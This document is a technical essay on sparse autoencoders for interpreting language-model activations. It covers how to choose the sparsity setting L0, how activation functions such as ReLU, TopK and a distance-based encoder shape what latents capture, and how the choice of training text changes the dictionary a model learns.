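| L0 setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | Every other latent contains much of the common feature, and the latents for the ten or so most frequent features are badly broken |
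| 4 | Every other latent contains some of the common feature, and about five latents are badly broken |
| 5 | All 20 features recovered |
| 6 | Small errors with no pattern |
| 8 | Most latents badly broken, still with no pattern |

When L0 is too low, wrong directions reconstruct the input better than the correct ones, so training favours them. When L0 is too high, the correct directions can reconstruct the input perfectly, but so can many others, and the loss does not favour the correct ones. Different runs could then settle on different directions, as they do in a crowded plane.

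In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether an SAE could recover from a bad start. The SAE learned the correct features when they started L0 at 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they started it at 2 and raised it to 11. So when the right L0 is uncertain, it is better to start too high and lower it.

They suggest that setting L0 too low may be worse than setting it too high, and the recovery test supports this. Their evidence on how many latents stay correct when L0 is too high is mixed. With an L0 of 18 instead of 11, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 8 instead of 5, which is too high by about the same proportion, most were broken.

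Training can also make the two failures cancel. In the 20-feature model, one SAE was trained on two reconstruction errors at once, one with an L0 of 4 and the other with an L0 of 8. With equal weights, the latents still contained some of the common feature. When the error at an L0 of 8 had 20 times the weight of the other, the SAE recovered all 20 features. This method still requires knowing roughly where the true L0 lies, because the two values have to be on either side of it, and the weight needs tuning.

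### Looking for the right value in real models

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require a list of features. If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their directions become more alike. The measure, which they call c_dec, is the average size of the cosine similarity over all pairs of the dictionary's m directions:

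c_dec = 2/(m(m − 1)) × (sum of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j)

Three perpendicular latents have a c_dec of 0. If each turns partly towards the same fourth feature, with a cosine of 0.3 to it, every pair has a cosine of 0.3 × 0.3, so c_dec rises to 0.09. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the researchers fitted the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made them overlap.

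They then trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents at many values of L0, on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, c_dec was high at low L0 and fell steeply to an elbow near an L0 of 200. Beyond the elbow, Llama's c_dec rose again from a clear minimum. Gemma's stayed almost flat over a long range that included its lowest point.

The second measure was sparse probing, using a benchmark of more than 100 tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025). A typical task is to decide whether a text is in French. The tester picks the few latents that best separate texts with the property from texts without it, then trains a simple classifier on only those latents' values. A high score means that a few latents carry the information. In both models, the scores peaked near the elbow.

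Layer 12 of Gemma gave a similar picture. There, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU.

Most public dictionaries have a much lower L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the published values for SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, and found that most were below 100. They conclude that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low. This is plausible but goes beyond their measurements. They measured a few layers of two models at one width, while the public dictionaries come from many models and widths.

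The right L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. In dictionaries of 25 latents trained on the 50-feature model, the cleanest latents appeared at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. Even at that L0, the latents contained some of the features that had no latent of their own. A narrow public dictionary may therefore need fewer than 200 active latents.

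In their experiments on width, though, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of only 40, about a fifth of the estimate for layer 12. The low L0 may have caused some of the faults they measured in both.

### How far to trust the two measures

The elbow and the probing peak are better evidence together than either is alone, because they depend on different halves of the SAE. c_dec depends only on the decoder's directions, and the probing score depends only on when and how strongly the latents fire. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed the second point by shuffling the directions in a Gemma dictionary so that each latent had another latent's direction, which left the probing accuracy at 0.881. Comparing the two measures is the kind of independent check that Massimi asks for, although both came from the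 same set of dictionaries.

A dictionary can get a good (low) c_dec score without describing anything in the model. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would score only about 0.017, and repeated copies of any 2,304 perpendicular directions would score almost 0. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing dictionaries that differ in L0 and little else. The argument for it also assumes that the true features are perpendicular. A model may well store related features, such as the names of similar animals, in similar directions, and a dictionary that copied them faithfully would score worse.

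Locating the elbow of a curve is also partly a matter of judgement. In the toy models, the true L0 was at the minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the elbow for Gemma because the minimum was too broad to be useful, and the probing scores helped justify that choice. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, and think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry that have no probing tasks yet.

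Sparse probing has the opposite weakness, since its scores are repeatable but the test is easy. Chanin audited six common SAE benchmarks and found this version of sparse probing the most reliable. Rerunning it on the same dictionary changed the score by only about 0.002. But an SAE with random weights, adjusted to match the Gemma dictionary's L0, still reached an accuracy of 0.745.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. On a smaller set of tasks, with one latent per task and an L0 of 225, these SAEs scored 0.70, the same as fully trained ones. So a peak in probing scores is evidence that latents fire at useful times, but very weak evidence about whether they point in useful directions, which is what the theorem is about.

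The correct L0 also doesn't guarantee correct latents. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features crowded into 100 dimensions, with 20 present on an average input, and gave each SAE the right width and the right L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7–9%. The features were independent of one another, so correlations can't explain the failure. In the 50-feature model, recovery at the true L0 was probably perfect largely because the features were perpendicular.

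### The correct value without a true list

Every use of "correct" so far depends on a list of true features. A reader who commented on the earlier post accepted that there is a correct L0, but only insofar as the goal is to extract such features. A perspectivist can extend this objection, because a latent for A that includes some B can still fairly summarize the inputs with A, as it did in narrow dictionaries. The dictionary of mixtures was better as a summary in five numbers, with an error of 2.73 against 4.88.

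Someone who only wants to store activations in as little space as possible could accept that argument. But most people who make SAEs want to interpret the latents, and for them a low L0 has no benefit that makes up for its drawbacks. If you want a short description, you can train at a higher L0 and look only at the five strongest latents on each input. Those five won't add up to the activation as closely, but each will be easier to interpret.

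Mixed latents also cause problems that don't depend on anyone's list of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that steering with one can push the model towards combinations that never occur, such as a word that refers to a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. They suspect this is one reason steering with SAEs often disappoints, though they did not test it. You could still learn from a mixed latent which features tend to occur together, but you can learn that from a cleaner dictionary by counting how often its latents fire on the same input.

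Agreement between seeds doesn't justify a low L0 either. The sparser TopK dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues had more stable latents, but correlations in the data push every run towards the same mixtures of features, so the same wrong direction can recur across seeds.

A very low L0 is therefore a fault for nearly every purpose that people have for SAEs, even if no true list exists. The case for one exact value is much weaker. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a benchmark of artificial activations with 16,384 known features, about 34 of which are present on an average input. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on it, since real dictionaries are probably also narrower than the list of features they are meant to capture. As they raised L0 from 15 to 45, the latents missed fewer of the inputs that contained their feature but fired on more inputs that did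 not. Someone who uses a latent to screen for dangerous requests may prefer fewer misses, while someone who wants to label a latent from its examples may prefer fewer false firings.

On the same benchmark, Chanin compared two scores based on the known features. As L0 rose, the match between the latents' directions and the true directions improved slowly or levelled off. A combined score for firing on the right inputs fell steadily for four of the five types of SAE, and peaked at an L0 of about 25–30 for the fifth, Matryoshka. So even when all the true features are known, the best L0 for a narrow dictionary depends on what the dictionary is for. A good L0 also doesn't make the latents very accurate. The best SAE scored about 0.88 out of 1 for firing on the right inputs, while classifiers trained directly on the known features scored 0.97.

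This leaves a range of acceptable L0 values, which probably starts near 200 for a dictionary of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The upper end is harder to place because c_dec hardly changes across a wide span of L0 values at layer 5. Within the acceptable range, the choice of L0 depends on which errors you can tolerate, so two researchers with different uses can choose different values and both be right. The range has to be found again for each width and each model, which for now means training a series of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried using c_dec to adjust L0 automatically during training, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of manual tuning in language models. *SoftSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that chooses the number of latents separately for each input, but whoever trains it still has to set the average.

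A single L0 may also not suit every latent in a dictionary. At layer 12 of Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly inputs projected onto the directions of BatchTopK dictionaries. A latent that mixes many features should project at least a little, positively or negatively, onto most inputs. At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the projections were spread widely around zero, as expected from mixtures, and at 200 the spread was much narrower. At 750, most projections were even closer to zero than at 200, but a second group had appeared at high values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become purer while others had become more mixed, so that an L0 of 750 was too low for the purer latents and too high for the more mixed ones. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, may reduce this problem, since its probing score fell much less at high L0.

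## The activation function

The sparsity setting fixes how many latents fire on an average input, and the activation function determines which ones. The activation function also limits the set of inputs on which any one latent can fire. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. It argues that each type of SAE can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry, so the types are not interchangeable.

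### Half-spaces and pyramids

ReLU and TopK each replace the list of pre-activations with the nearest list of a permitted kind, and JumpReLU combines steps that do this. ReLU permits any list without negative numbers. TopK also requires that at most k entries be above zero. With k = 1 and the earlier pre-activations 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, keeping only the 3.0 moves the list by a squared distance of 1.2² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 1.85, and keeping any other entry would move it much further. JumpReLU first subtracts the threshold and applies ReLU, then adds the threshold back for every latent that passed.

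A ReLU latent with encoder row e and offset b fires on every input x for which e·x + b is above zero. These inputs form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but leaves it flat. So a single ReLU or JumpReLU latent can fire on all of a concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest of the data.

Under TopK, a latent fires when its pre-activation is among the k largest. If the encoder has no separate offset for each latent, this depends on comparisons such as e₁·x > e₂·x. Doubling x doubles both sides, so only the direction of x matters. The inputs that make a given set of k latents fire therefore form a flat-sided cone with its tip at the origin, and each latent fires in every cone whose set includes it. A latent can then isolate a concept only if the concept lies in a different direction from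 the others. With separate offsets, the length of x can matter too.

TopK also uses the same k for every input, which suits the data only if every concept has about the same number of dimensions. Real concepts probably vary, since the days of the week form a circle in two dimensions, while the truth of a statement seems to lie along a single direction. BatchTopK at least partly avoids this problem because it lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

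### Two tests with artificial clusters

To test separability, Hindupur and colleagues generated six clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. The clusters were 60° apart around a centre and alternately 1 and 3 units away from it. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the other five. But the three inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any line with an inner cluster on one side has at least one outer cluster on the same side.

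They trained SAEs with 128 latents on these points and scored each latent by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its firing that falls within the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster on which it fires). The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for an outer cluster but at most about 0.5 for an inner one. The flat boundary explains only part of this shortfall. A half-plane can contain one inner cluster, one outer cluster and nothing else, which gives a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, but training did not find that boundary.

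TopK also performed worse than its geometry allows. All six clusters lie in different directions, so TopK latents could have isolated each of them, but they scored rather poorly on both kinds. According to Hindupur and colleagues, the TopK dictionaries with more active latents used just two latents as axes for the whole plane, which reconstructs the points well but does not separate the clusters. The activation function therefore limits what a latent can isolate, but training to minimise reconstruction error may not come close to that limit.

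The second experiment tested TopK's other assumption, using five clusters that had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but each had about the same total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so k = 8 was enough for the smallest cluster but not for the others. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the clusters with more dimensions, and explained over 80% of the variance in nearly all of them at nearly every sparsity setting. But when many latents were active, some fired on several clusters.

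Here too, TopK could have done better. If a dictionary had two opposite latents for each axis of a round cluster centred on the origin, TopK would keep the axes along which each point lies farthest from the origin. It could then explain just over 80% of the variance with k at about a third of the cluster's dimension. The largest cluster, with 126 dimensions, would need 252 such latents, and the dictionaries had 512. But a fixed k would still use as many latents for a point from the 6-dimensional cluster as for one from the 126-dimensional cluster.

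### An encoder that measures distance

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), to handle both cases. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder computes the squared distance from x to every prototype. It multiplies each distance by −s, where s is a learned scale. It then shifts all the results by the same amount, so that the positive values sum to 1, and sets the rest to zero.

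Suppose the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. With s = 1, the scores are −0.2, −0.5 and −2.0. Adding 0.85 gives 0.65, 0.35 and −1.15, so two latents fire. With s = 4, the scores are −0.8, −2.0 and −8.0, and adding 1.8 leaves only the first above zero, at 1. The number of active latents can thus vary between inputs. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses the same rule, called sparsemax, to let this number vary.

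A SpaDE latent fires only in a region around its prototype, so it can isolate a cluster that other clusters surround. In two dimensions, SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and outer clusters. In the second experiment, SpaDE, at one setting, used almost exactly as many latents on each cluster as the cluster had dimensions.

SpaDE has its own assumption, that distance separates concepts. Hindupur and colleagues add that its latents can become too specialised if training makes them very sparse, and SpaDE did appear to split one of the six clusters in two. They tested only mutually exclusive concepts, so each input belonged to exactly one.

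This last limit matters for language models, where many features are present at once. In the coloured shapes example, suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and there is a prototype at twice each direction. A red circle is then half the "red" prototype plus half the "circle" prototype, and its squared distance from each is 2. SpaDE's training penalty is the sum of the squared distances weighted by the latents' values, so the penalty for the red circle is also 2. With a prototype at "red circle" itself, the penalty would be 0. SpaDE therefore favours the nine fused latents over the six that show how the network builds its representation.

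### A small grammar and a vision model

Hindupur and colleagues designed the clusters to break the older functions' assumptions, so SpaDE's success on them confirms the geometry but doesn't show that networks store concepts this way. They therefore trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from a simple English-like grammar and decomposed its activations with 256 latents. The parts of speech formed clusters with different numbers of dimensions, and TopK needed a different k for each to bring the error below 5%. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different L0 for each part of speech. Tuning did not favour SpaDE, because they reported the best results from a range of settings for the other functions but reused SpaDE's settings from the cluster experiments.

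They also trained dictionaries of 200 latents on activations from the vision model DINOv2 for images in ten classes. SpaDE had the most selective latents for every class, and its best latents scored 1 for tench, English springers, French horns and gas pumps. Other SpaDE latents fired on parts of objects, such as fish fins or church windows. This is better evidence that some concepts in a trained network lie in separate regions. But each image belonged to exactly one class, which again suits an encoder that sorts inputs by distance.

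### What several latents capture together

All these F1 scores are for single latents. A pair of ReLU latents can pick out an inner cluster that a single ReLU latent can't. For example, if the horizontal axis runs through one inner cluster, latent A could fire where 0.87x + 0.5y is above 0.43 and latent B where 0.87x − 0.5y is above 0.43.

| Cluster (angle, distance from centre) | Latent A | Latent B | Both |
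|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 1 | Fires | Fires | Yes |
| 60°, 3 | Fires | Silent | No |
| 120°, 1 | Silent | Silent | No |
| 180°, 3 | Silent | Silent | No |
| 240°, 1 | Silent | Silent | No |
| 300°, 3 | Silent | Fires | No |

Each latent has an F1 of 0.67 on the inner cluster at 0°. Requiring both to fire raises it to 1.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a general condition in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Some finite group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept by all firing together if the smallest convex region around the concept (one without dents or holes) contains no points outside the concept. If it does contain such points, as when a ring has another concept at its centre, no group can isolate the concept this way.

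The condition concerns only whether suitable latents could exist, so Zhang and colleagues also tested trained dictionaries. For a surrounded cluster in a plane, F1 rose from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven, and from 0.441 with one TopK latent to 0.958 with three. On activations from another vision model, five ReLU latents raised the score for tench from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star restaurant and shop reviews, three latents raised the score only from 0.541 to 0.590.

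Of 15 image and text concepts, 13 got their best ReLU score from several latents, but 12 got their best overall score from a single TopK latent. Competition gives a TopK latent several boundaries, because each competing latent can remove part of its region. Much of the difference between the two functions is therefore whether a concept's boundaries belong to one latent or several.

Groups of latents can also be useful for interpretation, although they are harder to read. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found that groups of latents distinguish parts of speech, and that these groups are small for some categories and larger for others. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found that a latent for forms of "add" and one for words about sorting fired together on "add", "insert" and "delete". Other pairs fired together far more often than expected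 but had no clear joint meaning.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives evidence against treating the whole set of active latents as a list of properties. It found that these sets match human categories no better than the original activations do. It also found that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many latents that fired on the noun alone, although the noun's properties are still present.

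### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Some concepts vary continuously, and language models often arrange them along curves or surfaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes for ages, temperatures, dates and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. The shapes affect what the model writes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the centre of "Wednesday" to the centre of "Thursday", the model's predictions shifted smoothly.

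Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways latents can represent a curve. In capture, a small group of latents acts as coordinates for the whole curve, and the same latents fire everywhere on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, as in the circle experiments on width. In dilution, which lies between the two, many partly redundant latents cover overlapping stretches.

They first trained TopK dictionaries on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Capture was best at k = 4 and worse at lower and higher values. They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama (ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka). On average, these SAEs diluted the curves, using many more latents to describe a curve than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most of them learned some latents that respond to the last digit, firing on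 every tenth year, and others that respond to the decade.

The types differed in where they drew their boundaries. Bhalla and colleagues mapped the space around the weekdays by marking which latent fired most strongly at each point. ReLU divided it along flat boundaries and TopK divided it by angle, as the geometry predicts, but both divided the same set of weekdays. Bhalla and colleagues note that different divisions of one curve can be equally valid, and that they may explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of this work, compares this to blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. A latent for cold weather and one for extreme heat each correctly describe one end of a temperature curve, but neither shows that the temperatures form a curve.

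To recover whole curves, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tend to fire together or tend not to, after allowing for how often each fires and for its links to other latents. This method recovered known groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the cosine similarity of their directions worked poorly. Two dictionaries could therefore have few matching directions and still cover the same curve, so a low match rate between a ReLU and a TopK dictionary isn't enough to show that they represent different concepts. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping after training as an unreliable workaround, because latents that belong to several groups make the pattern harder to detect.

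### Points and regions instead of directions

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a concept is a direction. It divides the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into thousands of regions, each with a centre and ten directions in which activations vary around it. It then describes an activation by the region it lies in and how it differs from that region's centre. One region in Llama covers film and fiction genres, and its directions separate themes such as fantasy, television series and detective stories.

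They tested the method on a benchmark that measures whether changing the right part of an activation changes the model's answer as intended, for example so that it places a city on another continent. The scores below are percentages for Gemma. The multiple-choice task concerns the model's record of which position holds the right answer.

| What the model represents | SAE | Regions | Centres of regions only |
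|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 |
| Position of the right answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 |

The comparison with SAEs may favour the regions, because Shafran and colleagues trained the regions on the benchmark's own training examples but took the SAE scores from published results. The last column avoids that problem because it uses the same regions without their internal directions. An activation's region is enough to identify a continent, a language or a country. Most of the information about the position of the right answer is in the variation within a region, so the model stores different kinds of information in different geometries.

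*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect points in particular. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to 1, so its output always lies within the shape that has those vectors as corners. The model then adds the outputs of all its heads, so an activation could be a sum of several such averages. For example, an image patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. On this account, concepts are corners or bounded regions, and pushing an activation further in one direction should stop helping once it reaches the corner.

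Fel and colleagues found that about ten corner points per image could reconstruct DINOv2's activations as well as an SAE did, but each set of corner points had to describe only one image, whereas the SAE used the same dictionary for all images. They call their evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce it. They also prove that there is generally more than one way to split such a sum of shapes. If their account is right, no encoder could recover the parts from a single layer's activations without further assumptions, although attention weights and earlier layers might supply the missing information.

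### Shrinkage and dead latents

Two other differences between activation functions have little to do with the geometry of concepts. The first is shrinkage, the loss of strength that an L1 penalty causes. A latent that fires alone loses the same amount whether it is strong or weak. With λ = 1, strengths of 3 and 1 fall to 2.5 and 0.5, so their ratio rises from 3 to 5.

The loss also depends on which other latents are active. Suppose two latents fire together, their directions have a cosine of c, and the encoder finds the strengths with the lowest loss. Each then falls short by

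λ / (2(1 + c))

With λ = 1, the shrinkage is 0.5 when the directions are perpendicular and 0.33 when their cosine is 0.5. A difference in one latent's strength between two inputs may therefore be due to different amounts of shrinkage. These distorted values don't make any question about the network easier to answer.

Shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty, not from ReLU's geometry. Recalculating the strengths of the same active latents without the penalty removes the shrinkage among them. TopK and JumpReLU normally have no L1 penalty. In SpaDE the values always sum to 1, so an L1 penalty would be the same for every input and would cause no shrinkage.

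The second difference is that many latents died in the sparsest ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries in the six-cluster experiment, while far fewer died in SpaDE. A dictionary with many dead latents is narrower than its maker intended and no better suited to another question. Changes to training can prevent most of these deaths, as Gao and colleagues showed for TopK, so a high death rate is a poor reason to reject an activation function's geometry. Both problems are faults whether we treat the activation function as a point of view or as a claim about the network.

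### A lens or a hypothesis

Hindupur and colleagues describe their main result in two ways that lead to different conclusions. They write that changing the type of SAE can expose some concepts and obscure others, which suggests that each type is useful for different concepts. They also write that an encoder's assumptions must match the true structure of the data. If so, choosing ReLU means making an assumption about the layer that may be false.

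For any single concept, it makes more sense to treat the choice of activation function as a hypothesis. Anyone with labelled examples can use a linear classifier to test whether a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else in the activations. If there is no such boundary, a ReLU latent labelled with that concept must fire on some inputs outside the concept or miss some within it, and a reader can't correct these errors from that latent alone.

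But a layer contains many concepts, and the results from Shafran and colleagues suggest that no single geometry fits them all. A ReLU latent may be right for a concept that lies along a single direction, while a distance-based latent is better for one that fills a separate region. Two dictionaries of the same layer can therefore be reliable for different concepts. To that extent, both are valid views of the layer, as long as the user has checked which concepts each one suits.

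The choice of activation function matters most to someone who reads latents one at a time. Much of the difference disappears when latents are read in groups, because several ReLU latents together can nearly match what TopK latents isolate, and different types of SAE divide the same curve of weekdays. By the translation test, these dictionaries disagree less than their single latents suggest. But no group of latents can recover what a dictionary leaves out. With k = 8, Hindupur and colleagues' TopK dictionary lost more than 20% of the variance of the 30-dimensional concept.

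ReLU latents also bear on whether a single neuron in the next layer could detect a concept. In a simple network, such a neuron also fires on one side of a flat boundary, so if no possible ReLU latent could isolate the concept, no single neuron there could detect it either. A trained dictionary is only weak evidence of this, because training missed the best boundary even for six clusters in a plane. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples is a more direct test.

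## The training data

The training text determines which concepts an SAE is exposed to during training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, measured the effect of this choice on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one dictionary on the Pile, which is mostly web text, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, with the same layer and identical settings. The researchers also formatted each passage of web text as a user's instruction, so the chat format alone can't explain the differences between the dictionaries.

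Each dictionary did better on the kind of text it was trained on:

| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 74.2% |

The gap was much wider for a single direction that earlier work had linked to whether chat models refuse a request. Kissane and colleagues computed this direction from the original activations, so it did not depend on either dictionary. They averaged the activations at the end of 64 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 64 harmless ones. When they rebuilt the activations with each dictionary and took the same difference, the chat dictionary's version was much closer to the original.

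To compare sparsity, researchers ranked each dictionary's latents by how much their average strength differed between harmful and harmless instructions. They then fitted a weighted sum of the top k directions to the refusal direction. More than 32 latents from the dictionary trained on web data were needed to fit it better than a single latent from the dictionary trained on chat data.

Kissane and colleagues suspect the cause is that web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful instructions. The web latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. Suppose a feature occurs on one token in 500 of chat but one in 50,000 of web text, and a latent for it would remove the same amount of error each time. That latent would lower the average error 100 times as much in chat, so training on web text is more likely to use the latent for something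 else. A wider web dictionary might have room for the feature, but Kissane and colleagues did not train one.

They also trained dictionaries on the base version of Qwen, which had no chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat data rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. So for this purpose, the choice of text mattered more than the choice between the base and chat models.

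These results come from one SAE per dataset on one small model, with no second seed for comparison. Since single latents can disappear with a new seed, another run might give a figure very different from 32. The advantage in rebuilding the whole direction is less likely to be due to chance. A new corpus can also change much of a dictionary. In two embedding models, dictionaries trained on different corpora shared only 26% to 59% of their latents.

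### Dictionaries for medicine

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained only on medical text with broad, general-purpose ones. The medical SAEs explained more of the variance and preserved the model's predictions better. A linear function of the activation could predict a good part of the broad SAEs' error, which suggests that they had missed directions a dictionary could have included. The medical SAEs' error was smaller and mostly nonlinear. This helps someone who studies medical text, but it doesn't make the medical dictionary a better description of the model as a whole. In the Qwen results, too, dictionaries did better on the kind of text they were trained on, and this held for both kinds of text.

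A narrow dictionary might also fit the quirks of one corpus instead of its subject. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tests this on the vectors that a search system uses to match medical questions with documents. The SAEs and the labels for their latents came from one corpus and were tested on five other medical corpora. Some sparsity helped reduce overfitting to the first corpus.

### What the data allow a dictionary to contain

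Changing the training text can also change how an SAE divides up properties that both corpora contain. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that explain why. Every dictionary at a minimum of the loss with an L1 penalty must meet these conditions, assuming an ideal encoder that can assign any non-negative strengths.

Take a latent i, and let cᵢⱼ be the cosine between its direction and the direction of latent j. Let f̄ⱼ be the average strength of latent j over the training data. The central condition is that

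(−cᵢ₁, −cᵢ₂, …, −cᵢₘ) lies in the convex hull of { u(x) : fᵢ(x) = 0 }

where uⱼ(x) = (fⱼ(x) − f̄ⱼ) / (f̄ⱼ − min fⱼ)

To check this, you collect all the inputs on which latent i is inactive and, for each input, record how far every latent is above or below its average. The cosines, with their signs reversed, must lie inside the convex hull of these records, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.

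For two latents that are each silent on some inputs, this implies a lower and an upper limit on the cosine:

1 − (largest f₂ while f₁ = 0) / f̄₂ ≤ c₁₂ ≤ 1 − (smallest f₂ while f₁ = 0) / f̄₂

Suppose latent 1 fires on dogs and latent 2 fires on Labradors. When latent 1 doesn't fire, there is no Labrador, so f₂ is 0 and both limits equal 1. The two latents can therefore coexist only if they have the same direction, which would effectively make them one latent.

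The reason is that the SAE can always lower its penalty by tilting the Labrador direction slightly towards the dog direction. Add a small amount ε of the dog direction to the Labrador direction, and lower the dog latent's strength by εf₂ on every Labrador. The rebuilt activation stays the same. Rescaling the tilted direction to length 1 raises the Labrador latent's strength by about εc₁₂f₂, so the total strength falls by

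ε(1 − c₁₂)f₂

This is a reduction whenever c₁₂ is below 1. It is possible only because the dog latent fires on every Labrador, so its strength there can go down. If the second property sometimes occurred without the first, the dog latent would need a negative strength on those inputs, which the SAE doesn't allow.

If two features never switch off separately, the saving continues until a single latent describes both. The same saving favoured one latent for "red circle" over separate latents for "red" and "circle". If dogs also occur without Labradors, the dictionary learns one latent for Labradors and one for all other dogs, which is called feature absorption. Dorrell derives a similar condition for features that have no latent. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for Labradors, the dog latent must take on some of the Labrador direction, as Chanin and colleagues found in narrow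 dictionaries.

The condition depends on which properties occur together in the training text, not on how the network uses them. If a corpus mentions Paris only in connection with France, a latent for Paris can't remain separate from one for France. Adding stories set in Paris, Texas could allow the two latents to remain separate without any change to the network.

### One latent for each ray

Dorrell also shows what the best dictionary would look like if it could have any number of latents. When two latents with different directions together rebuild an activation, a single latent that points straight at the activation can rebuild it equally well with less total strength, because a straight line is shorter than a route with a bend. Activations that lie in the same direction from the decoder's offset can share a latent, which fires more strongly for the more distant ones. The best unlimited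 dictionary therefore has one latent for each ray from the offset that contains activations. Activations very close to the offset need no latent, since the penalty would outweigh the gain.

In a small test, Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross. The dictionary used only four latents, one for each arm. Real activations rarely line up so neatly, so a language model's dictionary could keep splitting its latents until it was nearly an index of its training text. This suggests that a narrow corpus also risks more splitting. It contains fewer kinds of text, so a dictionary of the same width has more latents for each kind and may split it more finely, as a wider dictionary would.

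The number of latents a property gets can also depend on how common the property is. For activations that vary along a single line, the best offset is close to the median when the penalty is small. One latent is then enough for a property that is absent from more than half of the inputs, but if the property is present in more than half, the best dictionary has two latents pointing in opposite directions. In this simple setting, "French text" would get one latent in a mostly English corpus and two in a mostly French one.

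### Real dictionaries on distant text

Dorrell then tested an SAE that other researchers had trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with OpenWebText as the input text. On OpenWebText, none of the 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the condition. English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and code did. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers of GPT-2, violations were more common in layers farther from layer 8.

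Most of the violations were nested pairs, like dogs and Labradors, where one latent fires whenever the other does. One latent fires on occasional French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it fires widely, including whenever a latent for words such as "as" or "like" fires. Another latent fires on stray spaces in prose and on indentation in code. On code, it fires whenever a latent for positions inside nested indentation does. On web text, the nested-indentation latent fires on islands and beaches.

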